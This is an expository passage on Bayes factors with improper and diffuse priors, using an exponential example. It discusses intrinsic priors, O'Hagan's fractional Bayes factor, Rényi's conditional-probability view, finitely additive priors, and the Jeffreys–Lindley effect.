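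In the exponential example, one observation is enough for training, but if x = 3 is all you have, nothing is left for the test. Suppose you have two observations, 4 and 1. The Bayes factor for hypothesis 1 is 0.43 if you train on the 4 and 2.18 if you train on the 1. The usual solution is to average over the possible training samples, but the arithmetic average is 1.31 and the geometric average is 0.97, so they favor different hypotheses. The arithmetic average of the factors for hypothesis 0 is 1.38, which favors hypothesis 0 and contradicts the arithmetic average for hypothesis 1. The standard rule avoids this contradiction by always averaging the factors for the more complex hypothesis.

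With many observations, the arithmetic version behaves like an ordinary Bayes factor with a particular prior, called the *intrinsic prior*. For the exponential example, this prior has density

1/(1 + θ)².

This prior is proper, and its median is 1, the value of θ under hypothesis 0. It gives a probability of 82% to values between 0.1 and 10. For x = 3, the Bayes factor is 0.97, so the observation barely distinguishes the hypotheses. This result is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on the unit, because the prior takes its scale from the value being tested. But a person who uses this prior is no longer ignorant of scale under hypothesis 1.

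An intrinsic prior can still be improper without making the comparison arbitrary. *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025) uses one whose constant comes from parameters of the simpler model, so the constant cancels. Betancourt and colleagues avoid choosing an average by finding the training sample, real or imaginary, that maximizes the Bayes factor for the complex hypothesis. When x = 3, this gives an upper bound of 2.46, the same as the factor for the best-fitting θ.

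Anthony O'Hagan's *fractional Bayes factor*, from 1995, raises the density of all the data to a power b between 0 and 1 and uses the result for training, instead of setting aside particular observations. This removes the need for averaging, and reversing the hypotheses inverts the answer. The drawback is that you have to choose b. For the observations 4 and 1, the factor for hypothesis 1 is 1.22 if b is 1/2, which corresponds to training on one of the two observations, and 0.68 if b is 1/10. As b goes to zero, so does the factor, and the Jeffreys–Lindley effect returns.

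Robert also mentions scoring rules that ignore constant factors in the densities. These rules can rank hypotheses that have improper priors, but the size of the difference between two scores has no fixed meaning as evidence.

### What the constant means on each view

In Rényi's theory, c isn't arbitrary once both hypotheses share one system of weights. If exactly θ = 1 has weight 1 and the other values have density c/θ, changing c changes their weight relative to θ = 1. For example, given that θ is either exactly 1 or between 10 and 100, the odds on the range are c ln 10 to 1. Taraldsen and colleagues accordingly interpret an improper prior in a test as a family of conditional probabilities, as they do in estimation. This makes the theory consistent, but scale invariance determines only the form 1/θ, so the ignorant Bayesian has nothing from which to derive c, and if 1/θ expresses a belief,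 the belief is incomplete. Her prior odds on hypothesis 1 are infinite for every c, so 6.7c is her posterior odds and can't be used as a factor to multiply ordinary prior odds.

Someone with a scale-invariant finitely additive prior for θ needs no constant, but the result is worse. Suppose she gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Under hypothesis 1, the probability that x falls in any range such as 2 to 4 is zero, so if she learns that it did, she becomes certain of hypothesis 0. The same is true of 4 to 8 and every other doubling, so she knows in advance that learning which range contains x will make her certain of hypothesis 0. This is the same failure of conglomerability that exposed her to the two losing bets. Kass and Wasserman mention a finitely additive treatment by Guido Consonni and Piero Veronese that avoids the paradox by putting some probability arbitrarily close to the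 tested value, but not at it. This requires treating the tested value as special under the alternative too.

A proper prior gives a definite answer only to someone who knows where its limits are. The Bayes factor halves each time L is squared, so a subjectivist can't say that any sufficiently wide limits will do, as they could in estimation. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* widens the priors of both hypotheses together, and finds that the Bayes factor still depends on an arbitrary constant, now set by the relative rates at which the priors widen.

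Robert considers the limiting result coherent because someone who can't say anything about θ under hypothesis 1 shouldn't choose that hypothesis. That is a good reason not to accept hypothesis 1, but it is a poor reason to become certain of hypothesis 0. If x were 100, a person with wide enough limits would still prefer hypothesis 0, even though the chance of waiting that long under it is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

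If ignorance is instead modeled as a set of priors, the data need not favor either hypothesis. Over all the truncated 1/θ priors, the Bayes factor ranges from almost zero up to 2.46 for x = 3, and from almost zero up to 810 for x = 10. So even x = 10 doesn't favor either hypothesis for someone who can't rule out any of those priors.
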